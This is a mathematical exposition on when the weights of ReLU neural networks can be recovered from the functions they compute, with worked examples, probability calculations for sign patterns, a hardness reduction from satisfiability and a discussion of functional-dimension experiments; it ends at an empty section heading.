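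We still need to determine on which side of its boundary each unit is active. When x and y are both positive, the sum inside p has gradient (1, 1), with (1, 0) coming from u and (0, 1) from v, so both units are active there. The gradient of f determines the active sides of p and q in the same way. Just above and to the right of the origin, only q is active, and f has gradient (−2, −4). The gradient there would be (−3, −5) with p reversed, (0, 0) with q reversed and (−1, −1) with both reversed. Only the original choice of sides gives the correct gradient, and the value of f at any one point then gives the output bias.

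### The two conditions

This method needs a crossing for every weight between hidden layers, and the function has to show each crossing. In 2023, Grigsby and colleagues stated these requirements as two conditions on a network:

- The transverse pairwise intersection condition (TPIC) requires the boundaries of every two units in adjacent layers to cross. All boundaries, flat or bent, must also be in general position.
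- The Linear Regions Assumption (LRA) requires every linear region to consist of a single activation region. Two neighbouring activation regions then never share an affine function.

The example satisfies both. Its two second-layer boundaries each cross both first-layer lines, and its ten activation regions are ten separate linear regions.

TPIC generically fails with a single input or after a hidden layer of width one, because the boundaries then don't cross. LRA needs to hold only near the crossings. For generic settings, it holds wherever every layer after the first has at least one unit on, because a piece of a boundary can disappear only where an entire layer is off. In the example, p is off only when u + v < 1, and then u + 2v < 2, so q is on.

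### Four theorems

In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Kording (2020) turned this argument into an algorithm that recovers the weights layer by layer. Their theorem has no width condition, but it applies only to networks that meet both geometric conditions, and it doesn't establish which architectures have settings that meet them. The three later theorems all establish that an open set of identifiable settings exists, for different ranges of widths.

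| Theorem | Widths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Kording (2020) | any, if the setting meets TPIC and LRA | – |
| Phuong and Lampert (2020) | no layer wider than the one before, and all input and hidden widths at least 2 | (5, 4, 3, 1) |
| Grigsby and colleagues (2023) | every hidden layer at least as wide as the input | (2, 5, 3, 3) |
| Grillo and Montúfar (2026) | input and every hidden layer at least 2 | (3, 5, 2, 4, 1) |

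The condition in Phuong and Lampert's *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* overlaps with the 2023 condition only when every hidden layer has the same width as the input. Neither condition covers the last architecture in the table, which widens, narrows below the input width, and widens again.

Grigsby and colleagues made boundaries cross by giving later units positive weights and a large negative bias. Such a unit's hyperplane cuts every coordinate axis on its positive side, so it meets every ray that starts at the origin and stays in the non-negative orthant. A first-layer boundary extends to infinity, and the first layer generically maps rays along it to rays in the orthant. If the bias is negative enough, the new hyperplane meets the image of every first-layer boundary. They then repeated this step layer by layer.

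### Gaps in the earlier arguments

In an appendix, Grillo and Montúfar point out that the 2020 reconstruction theorem proves less than later work assumed. The theorem matches the weights of two settings that compute the same function if both meet TPIC and LRA. It doesn't rule out another setting that computes the function without meeting those conditions. The reconstruction of p and q above had the same limitation, because it assumed that the straight line of breakpoints came from one first-layer unit and that no breakpoints were hidden. Phuong and Lampert's theorem is stronger because it compares a setting with all other generic settings. The 2023 proof relied on the reconstruction theorem, so it needed a further argument to exclude settings that don't meet the theorem's conditions.

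In the appendix, Grillo and Montúfar also question whether the 2023 construction satisfies LRA. The construction makes boundaries cross, but a later layer may be entirely off around a crossing, which makes the function constant there and hides the crossing. They draw an example with architecture (2, 2, 2, 2), in which the third hidden layer is off around a point where boundaries from the first two layers cross.

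A third difficulty is that TPIC and LRA do not determine the directions of the units in the last hidden layer, because there is no later hidden layer to reveal them. We fixed the directions of p and q from the gradient of f, which works only if reversing a set of units always changes that gradient. In Ramakrishnan's three-unit counterexample, reversing some set of units leaves the gradient unchanged. Grillo and Montúfar exclude such cancellations through the rank condition in their definition of "generic".

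These gaps affect the proof of the 2023 theorem more than its conclusion, because the 2026 theorem covers all of the same architectures that have at least two inputs.

### The 2026 construction

Grillo and Montúfar build each layer from almost parallel boundaries, which cut a bounded part of the layer's input space into slabs without crossing there. The last unit faces the opposite way from all the others. The first unit is on beyond its boundary, the last is on up to its boundary, and these two ranges overlap, so at least one unit is on at every point in that part of the space. Each layer needs at least two units, because a single unit that switches there would be off on one side of its boundary.

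Here is a small case with two inputs. On the rectangle −1 ≤ x ≤ 2, −1 ≤ y ≤ 1, let

u = [x]₊ and v = [1 − x + 0.1y]₊.

The boundaries x = 0 and x = 1 + 0.1y meet only at y = −10, far outside the rectangle. We can choose one point on each, such as (0, 0) and (1, 0). The layer sends these to (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the plane of u and v, and the line through them is u + v = 1. In the input plane, this line becomes a path that rises along y = 10x to the origin, follows y = 0 to (1, 0) and then drops along x = 1. It therefore crosses both first-layer boundaries.

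A second-layer unit that switches at u + v = 1 has this path as its boundary. A unit with a nearby boundary has a slightly shifted path. For example, u + v = 1.05 gives a path that crosses the first-layer boundaries at (0, 0.5) and (1.05, 0.5). We can place the boundaries of any number of second-layer units close together, again with one unit facing the opposite way. Tilting the boundaries slightly makes the setting generic.

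The same method works for a layer of n units. We choose one point on each of its n boundaries. The pattern of on and off units ensures that the layer maps these points to n linearly independent vectors. Exactly one hyperplane contains all n vectors, and its preimage crosses all n boundaries.

The third layer's boundaries have to cross those of the second layer, but they don't need to cross those of the first. We can therefore work inside one first-layer slab, where the first layer is affine. In the example, the second-layer boundaries in the middle slab are the horizontal lines y = 0 and y = 0.5. These lines form new slabs, so we can repeat the step for the next layer. Each further layer uses a smaller part of the input space. All the crossings remain when we change the weights slightly, so the construction gives an open set of weights.

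### From the restricted class to all settings

The next step is to show that no other generic setting computes the same function. The function alone determines the breakpoints and the changes of gradient across them. At a visible crossing of two boundaries in a generic setting, either three or four of the pieces that meet there are visible. If all four are visible at every such crossing, every other generic setting for this function also satisfies LRA.

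The turns also show the order of the layers, because a boundary that turns at another must come from a later layer in every generic setting. In the constructed networks, these relations form chains through all the hidden layers. Another network with the same number of hidden layers can satisfy them only by assigning each boundary to the same layer as in the constructed network. Grillo and Montúfar strengthen TPIC slightly by requiring a connected piece of each boundary to contain the crossings, so that they can trace each boundary from one crossing to the next.

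The chains determine the depth as well. For an open set of parameter settings, no network with fewer hidden layers and generic weights computes the same function, however wide its layers are.

Non-generic settings don't have to respect this order. Consider

f(x, y) = min(0, max(y − x + 1, −y)),

whose breakpoints form three rays from the point (1, 0). Two networks that compute it are

−[[x]₊ − [y]₊ − 1]₊ + [[x]₊ − 2[y]₊ − 1]₊ and −[[y + 1]₊ − [2y − x + 1]₊ − 1]₊.

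At (5, 1), both networks output −1. The first layer produces the ray along y = 0 in the first network and the ray along x = 1 + 2y in the second. The first network isn't generic, because for y < 0 its two second-layer units switch between active and inactive along the same line and cancel. Grillo and Montúfar give a third network in which the remaining ray comes from the first layer.

They extend their theorem to all settings by counting dimensions. The non-generic settings have a lower dimension than the whole parameter space, even after we remove the standard symmetries, so the functions these settings compute also form a set of lower dimension. The functions of the constructed open set have full dimension, so most of them cannot be computed by any non-generic setting. This leaves a smaller open set in which every setting is identifiable among all settings.

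Every such architecture therefore reaches the maximum functional dimension d, which is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Each hidden unit has one bias and one scale factor, so d equals the number of weights plus the number of output biases. For the network with p and q, d = 15 − 4 = 11. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* shows that d also measures the size of the function class. If the weights are bounded and all hidden widths are at least two, the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within ε grows like ε^(−d).

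The same paper proves that any function-preserving map combines permutations and positive rescalings if it acts on the whole parameter space and is quasianalytic, which roughly means that its behaviour near one point determines it everywhere. Any hidden symmetry therefore acts on only part of the parameter space or is not quasianalytic.

### What "most ReLU networks" counts

In the title *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, "most" refers to architectures. The theorem proves that each architecture it covers has a non-empty open set of identifiable settings, but it doesn't establish what fraction of the parameter space they make up. The set's volume is positive but can be tiny, and the construction uses an unusual arrangement of almost parallel boundaries. Grillo and Montúfar list the volume of the identifiable set as an open question and call TPIC a relatively strong condition.

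### The exact share for two hidden layers

For one family of architectures, we can calculate the share. Suppose a network has d inputs and two hidden layers of widths n₁ and n₂, with 2 ≤ n₁ ≤ d. The first layer's outputs then generically fill the non-negative orthant. Put the incoming weights and bias of each second-layer unit in a row, so that the second layer becomes a table with n₂ rows and n₁ + 1 columns. By Theorem 13 of *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, a generic setting is non-identifiable exactly when at least one of these holds:

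- some row is entirely negative, which makes that unit always off;
- some row is entirely positive, which makes that unit always on;
- one weight column is entirely positive and all other entries, including the biases, are negative, so that the second layer hides a first-layer hyperplane.

The test depends only on the signs in the second layer, so the weights of the first layer and the output layer can take any generic values. The network with p and q has the sign rows (+, +, −) and (−, −, +), so it passes the test. Changing the bias of p from −1 to 1 would make the first row entirely positive and create a hidden symmetry.

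To calculate what share of parameter settings meet the criterion, suppose that each entry in the table is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. This holds if we choose the parameters uniformly from a ball centered at zero, or independently from continuous distributions that are symmetric about zero.

A row has n₁ + 1 signs, so the probability that they all agree is 2 · 2^(−(n₁+1)) = 2^(−n₁). The probability that no row has this defect is (1 − 2^(−n₁))^n₂. From this we subtract the settings that hide a hyperplane. For a given column, hiding fixes all n₂(n₁ + 1) signs, which has probability 2^(−n₂(n₁+1)). There are n₁ possible columns, and no setting can hide two hyperplanes at once. A row in a hiding setting always contains both signs, so we haven't already excluded any of these settings. The share of identifiable settings is therefore

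(1 − 2^(−n₁))^n₂ − n₁ · 2^(−n₂(n₁+1)).

For n₁ = n₂ = 2, we can check this by counting. Each row has eight possible sign patterns, and six of them contain both signs, so 36 of the table's 64 patterns have both signs in every row. Two of these hide a hyperplane, one with both rows equal to (+, −, −) and the other with both equal to (−, +, −). That leaves 34 of the 64, or about 53%. For widths of 5, the share is about 85%, and only about five patterns in a billion hide a hyperplane.

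Corollary 15 of the same paper gives bounds instead of the exact value. The lower bound is 1 − n₂ · 2^(−n₁) − n₁ · 2^(−n₂n₁), and the upper bound is (1 − 2^(−(n₁+1)))^n₂.

| n₁ | n₂ | Lower bound | Exact share | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 37.5% | 53.1% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 84.4% | 85.3% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 10 | below zero | 5.6% | 26.3% |

The exact share always lies between the bounds. The upper bound excludes only one of the two kinds of uniform row. The lower bound adds the probabilities of uniform rows as if no two could occur together, which overestimates the probability of hiding.

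The last row of the table shows that widening only the second layer makes identifiable settings rarer. Each added second-layer unit brings another row that could be uniform, while each added first-layer unit halves the chance that any given row is uniform. The expected number of always-on and always-off units is n₂/2^(n₁), so the share of identifiable settings stays high as long as n₂ is much smaller than 2^(n₁).

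The same kind of counting shows how much TPIC leaves out. A second-layer boundary crosses the first-layer hyperplane k only if the row still contains both signs after we remove the weight on unit k. A row fails this test for some k if all its signs agree or if exactly one weight differs from everything else. The probability of failure is (n₁ + 1)/2^(n₁), so the share of settings that satisfy TPIC is (1 − (n₁ + 1)/2^(n₁))^n₂. This is 6% for widths of 2 and 35% for widths of 5, and LRA can only reduce it. Most identifiable settings in the smaller network therefore lie outside the class that the geometric conditions cover. For example, the boundary of

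[[x]₊ − [y]₊ + 1]₊

runs along y = 1 + [x]₊ and never meets the line y = 0. TPIC fails, but the second-layer unit is on along the whole of that line, so the function still shows it. The signs (+, −, +) pass the test of Theorem 13.

The proof of Theorem 13 describes only the generic part of each fiber, so "identifiable" means that no other generic setting computes the same function, up to permutation and scaling. The shares stay the same if we also compare each setting with the non-generic ones. Each non-generic setting computes only one function, so it can match at most one identifiable setting, up to permutation and scaling. The set of non-generic settings has lower dimension, so the identifiable settings they match have measure zero.

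The formula doesn't cover networks whose first layer is wider than the input. In those networks, a second-layer unit with mixed signs may never switch between active and inactive. With more hidden layers, the same can happen to any unit after the second layer. In these cases, the signs in one layer no longer determine whether hidden symmetries exist. For deeper networks, the evidence on how common hidden symmetries are comes from sampling.

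## Why checking unit by unit and layer by layer is not enough

The sign test for two hidden layers works only if the first layer is no wider than the input. For other networks, deleting redundant units until none are left does not guarantee an identifiable parameter setting, and neither does checking each pair of neighbouring layers separately.

### When no unit can be removed

A setting of the weights is minimal if no narrower network of the same depth can compute the same function. For sigmoidal networks, Sussmann gave conditions in 1992 under which a minimal setting is determined by its function, up to standard symmetries. Deep networks with polynomial activations of high enough degree are also identifiable at generic weights. But for ReLU networks, Grillo and Montúfar found an open set of minimal settings whose fibers have more dimensions than the standard symmetries produce.

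Two always-on units are enough to produce such a set. Take a network with two inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers of width two:

u = [x]₊ and v = [y]₊,

p = [u + 2v + 1]₊ and q = [3u + v + 2]₊,

with outputs 2p + q and p + 3q. These outputs equal 5u + 5v + 4 and 10u + 5v + 7. Since u and v can take any non-negative values, the output pairs fill a two-dimensional region of the plane. With only one unit in the second hidden layer, they would all lie on one line. With only one unit in the first, they would lie on a path made of straight pieces. Both layers therefore need two units, so the setting is minimal.

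But p and q are always on, so we can mix them and shift their biases without changing the function. This generically gives four hidden degrees of freedom, as it does for any two always-on units between layers of width two. Small changes to the weights don't remove these degrees of freedom.

One could object that the second hidden layer only applies an affine map here, so we could delete it. The resulting network with one hidden layer is identifiable. Perhaps the definition of minimality is too weak, because it allows us to narrow layers but not to remove them.

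A stricter definition wouldn't help, though. In the earlier example

f(x₁, x₂) = [[x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ − 1]₊

the second layer hides the line x₁ = 0, so we can move it, although neither layer has a redundant unit. The network also needs both hidden layers, because the breakpoints of f form three rays that start at (1, 0), while the breakpoints of any network with one hidden layer form complete lines. The same is true of all nearby settings.

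### Checking neighbouring layers in pairs

For deep polynomial networks, showing that each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable can be enough to show that the whole network is identifiable. Proposition 16 of *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* shows that this fails for ReLU networks. If neither of the first two hidden layers is wider than the layer before it, three ReLU layers can have weights for which the first and second layers are identifiable as a pair, and so are the second and third, but the three together are not.

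We can build a small example by adding a third ReLU layer to the p and q above:

r = [2p + q + 1]₊ and s = [p + 3q + 1]₊.

Suppose we lower the bias of p from 1 to 0 and raise the biases of r and s to 3 and 2. The network still computes r = 5u + 5v + 5 and s = 10u + 5v + 8, so the three-layer function is the same. But each pair of layers, taken alone, now computes a different function.

| Layers | Input | Output before | Output after |
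|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | (0, 0) | p = 1 | p = 0 |
| Second and third | (−1, 0) | r = 1 | r = 3 |
| All three | (0, 0) | r = 5 | r = 5 |

The change is visible in the first pair because that pair's output includes p. In the full network, only the third layer receives p, and its biases compensate for the change. In the second pair, the change is visible only at inputs such as (−1, 0), which the first layer never produces.

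Both pairs are identifiable, so any other change, apart from the standard symmetries, would also show up in them. The outputs of each pair are always positive, so the ReLUs on those outputs have no effect. Each pair is therefore equivalent to a network with one hidden layer, two visible lines of breakpoints and no set of units whose slopes cancel.

It would be fairer to test later pairs only on non-negative inputs. That would catch this example, since p and q are always on there, but it still isn't enough in general. Consider a network with three hidden layers:

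u = [x]₊ and v = [y]₊,

p = [2u − v + 1]₊ and q = [u − v]₊,

t = [p − q + 1]₊,

whose output is t. The units p and q both switch on non-negative inputs, and so does t, at q = p + 1. We can check that every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable on the inputs allowed by the fairer test, including the pair formed by t and the output layer.

However, 2u − v + 1 is always greater than u − v, so the first two layers never make q larger than p. In the full network, t is therefore always on, and we can raise its bias from 1 to 2 and lower the output bias by 1 without changing the function. To check t properly, we need to know which pairs (p, q) the earlier layers can produce. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* reaches the same conclusion about deeper networks, that one has to track the image of all the earlier layers and how the next layer's hyperplanes cut it.

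### Rules that generate every equivalence

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* gives a finite set of rewriting rules that connects every pair of networks that compute the same function, even if no local check is enough. In that paper, a set of rules is complete for a class of networks if finitely many applications of the rules can turn any network in the class into any other network in the class that computes the same function.

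The simplest rules act within one hidden layer. For example,

[2x]₊ = [2x − 1]₊ − [1 − 2x]₊ + [−2x]₊ + 1

replaces one unit with three. For tanh networks, rules of this kind are complete, and the single identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t) generates all of them. For ReLU networks they can't be complete, because they never change the number of hidden layers. The paper's example is

[1 − [1 − x]₊]₊ = [x]₊ − [x − 1]₊.

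Both sides are 0 up to x = 0, rise to 1 at x = 1 and stay there. The network on the left has two hidden layers, and the one on the right has one.

The missing rules come from Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Its basic operations are easy to write with ReLUs.

| Operation | Truth value | With ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| not x, written ¬x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
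| x and y, written x ⊙ y | max(0, x + y − 1) | [x + y − 1]₊ |
| x or y, written x ⊕ y | min(1, x + y) | 1 − [1 − x − y]₊ |

When x and y are 0 or 1, these are the ordinary logical operations. If a ReLU network has integer weights and biases and its output stays between 0 and 1 for inputs in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, some formula built from these operations computes the same function on the cube. A theorem by Chang guarantees that if two formulas always have the same truth value, we can rewrite one as the other by applying the axioms of the logic finitely many times.

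Some axioms correspond to familiar symmetries. The axiom x ⊙ y = y ⊙ x, for example, only reorders units. Associativity, x ⊙ (y ⊙ z) = (x ⊙ y) ⊙ z, changes several layers at once:

[x + [y + z − 1]₊ − 1]₊ = [[x + y − 1]₊ + z − 1]₊.

On the cube, both sides equal [x + y + z − 2]₊. The inner unit switches on the plane y + z = 1 on the left and on x + y = 1 on the right, but the function doesn't bend along either plane. Since x is at most 1, the outer unit on the left can be on only where the inner unit is on, and the same argument works on the right with z in place of x. The later layer again hides a breakpoint. The identity can fail outside the cube. At (3, 0, 0), for example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.

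Associativity can also relate networks with different widths. The paper gives the example

[[4x − 3]₊ + [2x − 1]₊ − 1]₊ = [3[2x − 1]₊ − 2]₊,

where both sides equal [6x − 5]₊. The left network has two units in its first hidden layer and the right network has one. Their formulas both join six copies of x with ⊙, and only the brackets differ.

A rewriting step may involve a formula that is spread over several layers. The axiom

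(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x

states that two ways of computing max(x, y) agree. In a network, one layer computes x ⊙ ¬y and the next combines it with y, so to apply the axiom we first have to merge the two layers into a single node that computes max(x, y). No single ReLU unit can do this, because max(x, y) has two different non-zero gradients. The intermediate steps therefore aren't always ReLU networks, and a derivation doesn't trace a path through parameter space. The theorem also doesn't give the dimension of a fiber or identify which settings of one architecture belong to it.

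### What the classification covers

The main theorem covers non-degenerate networks that map the cube to [0, 1] and have one output and integer weights and biases. A network is non-degenerate if no hidden unit is zero on the whole cube or positive on the whole cube, no two units in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias, and every unit has a non-zero outgoing weight. Neither non-degeneracy nor minimality implies the other. The network with 4x − 3 and 2x − 1 above is non-degenerate but not minimal, because its first layer needs only one unit. The minimal network with outputs 2p + q and p + 3q is degenerate, because p and q are always positive.

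The paper extends the result to finite sets of inputs, and to rational and real weights by adding axioms for division and for multiplication by real numbers. These axioms introduce the scaling symmetry. For real weights, any bounded box can replace the cube, because adjusting the weights and biases can compensate for a change of units.

What counts as a difference in depth depends on the domain. In the example [1 − [1 − x]₊]₊, the inner ReLU does nothing when x is between 0 and 1, because 1 − x is never negative there. The paper therefore calls this symmetry "pseudo-deep" on the unit interval. On the whole line, however, the inner ReLU keeps the output from rising above 1.

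If two networks agree on a large enough box, they agree on the whole input space. Each activation pattern of the two networks together defines a region on which both are affine, and the box is large enough if it includes an open part of every such region. But how large it has to be depends on the networks.

### How hard it is to decide whether two networks are equal

Even when a derivation exists, finding it may take a long time. For networks with two hidden layers and a first layer no wider than the input, Proposition 14 of *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two generic settings compute the same function. The algorithm follows from the description of the fibers.

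To compare two networks, we can first delete any units that are always off. If the second layer hides no first-layer hyperplane, the networks' first layers must match up to the order and scale of their units. We then compare the second layers on non-negative inputs by checking their hyperplanes, the gradient jumps across them and the affine function on one region.

If a first-layer hyperplane is hidden, the others must still match, and we only have to check whether an allowed translation explains the difference in the hidden one. With a single second-layer unit, there may also be 2^(n₁−1) combinations of flips, where n₁ is the width of the first layer. We don't need to try them all, because we can tell which units have flipped by comparing the directions of the matched units.

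Without the width condition, the problem is much harder. We can see this by encoding the satisfiability problem as a network. In that problem, we have n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and we must decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Like subset-sum, this is NP-complete, even with three terms per clause.

Use one real input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The distance from an input x to the nearer of 0 and 1 is

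[x]₊ + [−x]₊ − [2x − 1]₊ + 2[x − 1]₊,

so four first-layer units can compute it. Let D be the sum of these distances over all the variables. For each clause, add a first-layer unit that measures how badly the input violates it. For "a or b or not c", this unit is [1 − a − b − (1 − c)]₊. Let P be the sum of these penalties, and let the second hidden layer have the single unit

g = [1/2 − D − P]₊.

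If some assignment satisfies every clause, D and P are both zero at that point, so g = 1/2. If no assignment does, rounding each coordinate of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives a point that violates some clause, and that clause's penalty there is 1. Moving back to the original input can lower that penalty by at most D. So D + P is at least 1 and g is zero everywhere.

For example, the assignment a = b = 1 satisfies the clauses "a or b", "not a or b" and "a or not b", and g = 1/2 there. Adding "not a or not b" makes the puzzle unsolvable. The new clause has penalty 1 at (1, 1), which turns g off there. At (1/2, 1/2), none of the four penalties is positive, but D = 1, so g is off there too.

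Two networks that differ only in the outgoing weight of this unit, so that one outputs g and the other 2g, compute the same function exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An efficient test for equality would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem efficiently. The difficulty doesn't depend on special weights. The sum inside g is at most −1/2 everywhere when the puzzle has no solution and reaches 1/2 when it has one, so small enough random changes make both weight settings generic without changing the answer. These networks lack a narrow first layer, since theirs has four units per input plus one per clause. This fits the assessment in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* that its results lie near a boundary of tractability.

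Proving that two networks differ is easier, because one input that gives different outputs is enough. But random sampling may miss every such input. If a puzzle with ten variables has exactly one solution, g is positive on at most (1/2)¹⁰/10! of the cube, or about three parts in ten billion.

These are worst cases, and most pairs of different networks are easier to tell apart. An exact test can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases according to which units are on and bounds the output in each case. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* uses such a method in one step of converting a general formula graph back into a network.

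The same construction makes it hard to check a single unit. Deciding whether g is always off means deciding whether the puzzle has no solution, so it can be hard to verify even that a network is non-degenerate.

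## How often randomly initialized networks have hidden symmetries

In deeper networks, the signs of the weights no longer determine whether a parameter setting has hidden symmetries, and checking even one unit exactly can be as hard as the satisfiability problem. But we can draw weights at random and measure the functional dimension, the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the function. If this number is below its maximum, the function does not determine all the parameters.

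### The rank of a Jacobian

Grigsby and colleagues defined functional dimension in 2022 using the vector of a network's outputs at a finite set of inputs. The Jacobian of this vector contains the derivative of each entry with respect to each parameter, and its rank is the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter these outputs. The functional dimension is the largest rank that any finite set of inputs gives. The definition leaves out inputs at which a derivative doesn't exist, which have measure zero for almost every parameter setting.

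Scaling limits the rank. Suppose a hidden unit has incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a. Replacing these with cw, cb and a/c leaves every output the same, so the derivative of each output with respect to c is zero. At c = 1 this gives

Σ wᵢ ∂f/∂wᵢ + b ∂f/∂b − Σ aₖ ∂f/∂aₖ = 0

at every input, which is a linear relation between columns of the Jacobian. Each hidden unit gives one such relation, and for generic weights the relations are independent. The rank is therefore at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Special settings can't exceed this bound either. If one did, every setting close enough to it would too, including generic ones.

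Grigsby and colleagues work through an example with architecture (1, 2, 1):

f(x) = [a₁[w₁x + b₁]₊ + a₂[w₂x + b₂]₊ + c]₊

with w₁ = 2, b₁ = −5, w₂ = −1, b₂ = 4 and a₁ = a₂ = c = 1. The sum inside the outer ReLU is always at least 1, so the outer ReLU has no effect. The function bends at 2.5 and 4, and its slopes are −1, 1 and 2. Here is the Jacobian for five inputs, with a column for each of the seven parameters.

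| x | w₁ | b₁ | w₂ | b₂ | a₁ | a₂ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The column for a₁ is twice the column for w₁ minus five times the column for b₁. The column for a₂ is four times the column for b₂ minus the column for w₂. The other five columns are independent, so the rank is 5, which equals the bound 7 − 2.

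Poorly placed inputs give a lower rank. If none lies between 2.5 and 4, or none lies above 4, the inputs sample only two straight lines, and the rank is at most 4 however many inputs we use. If we draw 500 inputs (a hundred times the maximum rank of 5) from a standard normal distribution, the chance that any of them exceeds 4 is only about 1.6%, so we would almost always measure a rank of 4 or less.

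### What a computed rank can show

The rank computed from a sample of inputs is a lower bound on the functional dimension, and it is exact if it reaches the maximum. A lower rank may be due to a hidden symmetry or to an activation region that the inputs missed, so sampling can make hidden symmetries look more common than they are.

Full rank, however, excludes only continuous changes near the setting. The earlier identity

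[1 − [x]₊]₊ = 1 − [1 − [1 − x]₊]₊

relates two settings of architecture (1, 1, 1, 1). Both have functional dimension 4, the maximum for six parameters and two hidden units. So do all nearby settings, and each of them has a similar partner. An open set of settings therefore has full rank and hidden symmetries. Reversing units whose slopes cancel also escapes a rank test.

Grigsby and colleagues proved in 2023 that if the standard symmetries account for all equivalences within a small ball of parameter settings, every setting in the ball has the maximum functional dimension. They did not prove the converse, although in their figure captions they treat full dimension as the absence of hidden symmetries. The share of networks with full computed rank is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share that is identifiable, because missed regions lower the count of full-rank networks and the rank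 computation does not detect discrete symmetries. For networks with two hidden layers and a first layer no wider than the input, only the missed regions matter, because every generic network that is not identifiable has an always-off unit, an always-on unit or a hidden hyperplane, and each of these lets a parameter vary continuously.

### The 2023 experiment

Grigsby and colleagues tested networks with one output and three, four or five hidden layers. The input and hidden layers all had the same width, either 5, 10 or 15. They drew 5,000 parameter settings for each architecture. They sampled the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, a standard choice for ReLU networks. They sampled the biases from a normal distribution with variance 0.01.

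The networks had no bias in the output layer, so their maximum functional dimension equals the number of weights. For three hidden layers of width 5, this is 3 · 25 + 5 = 80. The rank was computed at 100 times as many standard normal inputs as the maximum dimension, or 8,000 in this case.

| Hidden layers | Width | Maximum dimension | Networks that reached it | Networks that must fall short because of signs |
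|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 80 | 25% | 21% |
| 3 | 10 | 310 | 48% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 15 | 690 | 66% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 5 | 130 | 1% | 43% |
| 5 | 10 | 510 | 3% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 15 | 1,140 | 5% | 0.2% |

With 5,000 draws, random error in these shares is at most about 1.4 percentage points, so the trends with depth and width aren't due to chance. In a second set of runs, Grigsby and colleagues kept the input dimension at 5 and widened only the hidden layers. The share of networks with full dimension again fell with depth, but it also fell slightly with width. The increase with width in the first set of runs therefore depended on widening the input as well.

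They also varied the number of inputs for networks with three hidden layers of width 5. The share had almost stopped changing when that number reached 100 times the maximum dimension. In plots that each combine 20,000 draws, using only twice as many inputs as the maximum dimension gave somewhat lower ranks but the same patterns.

### Why depth lowers the rank

The last column of the table covers only always-off and always-on units that we can recognize from the signs of their own weights and bias. Either kind of unit lowers the functional dimension, except that a single always-on unit in the last hidden layer does not lower it here, because there is no output bias to absorb a shift. All signs are equally likely and independent, so we compute the shares by multiplying probabilities.

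Every added layer has the same chance of containing one of these defects, so the share of networks with full dimension tends to zero as depth grows at a fixed width. But at width 15, these defects alone would take about 1,500 layers to halve that share, whereas the measured share fell from 66% to 5% with two extra layers. Most of the shortfall in the wider networks must have other causes.

Grigsby and colleagues suggest that depth makes the activity of individual units more variable. This makes it more likely that a unit is off everywhere or that a later layer erases what earlier layers computed. A calculation for very wide layers with no biases shows part of this effect. Two inputs at right angles lead to first-layer outputs about 71° apart, and the angle shrinks to 60° after the second layer and 53° after the third. The chance that a randomly drawn unit is on for one input and off for the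 other is the angle between them as they enter its layer, divided by 180°. It falls from 50% in the first layer to 40%, 34%, 29% and 26% in the next four. Later units therefore switch on or off less often over the same set of inputs, which leaves fewer places where the function provides evidence of their weights.

Grigsby and colleagues point to crossings between boundaries to explain the effect of width. Two boundaries fail to cross only if one curves away from the other in every direction, which they expect to become exponentially unlikely as the input dimension grows. This would also explain why widening the hidden layers alone didn't help. They conclude that the probability of having no hidden symmetries approaches 1 as width and input dimension increase together. The data are consistent with this, but the highest share they report is 66%, and with five hidden layers the share had reached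 only 5% at width 15.

The function can still determine most of the weights when the dimension falls short of the maximum. For example, at width 15 with three hidden layers, a shortfall of 16 dimensions is about 2% of the total.

### The spacing of the peaks

When many networks had full functional dimension, the dimensions of the rest formed several peaks below it, spaced approximately one network width apart. Grigsby and colleagues reasoned that an always-off unit should lower the dimension by twice the width, and a pair of units that are never on together should lower it by one, so neither explains the spacing. They did not establish the cause, but thought that collapsed regions or activations confined to a subspace might be responsible.

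An always-off unit reduces the dimension by twice the width only if the next layer is as wide as the previous one. In the last hidden layer of these networks, each unit has only one outgoing weight, so an always-off unit reduces the dimension by the width plus one, which is 6, 11 or 16 for widths 5, 10 and 15. Two always-on units in that layer cause the same reduction, because only their sum reaches the output. Both cases fit a spacing of approximately the width.

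It is less clear whether always-off units are common enough to explain the whole shortfall. At width 15 with three hidden layers, nearly 3% of the units in the last hidden layer would have to be off on every sampled input. A unit is certain to be off if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, but this is true of only one unit in 65,536. The rest would have to be units with mixed signs that never turn on for any input, or that turn on only for inputs outside the sample. Recording which units stayed off on every sampled input would test this explanation directly. The peaks do suggest that most of the loss comes from whole units, since pairs of units that are never on together would remove one dimension at a time and blur the peaks.

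### From 85% to 25%

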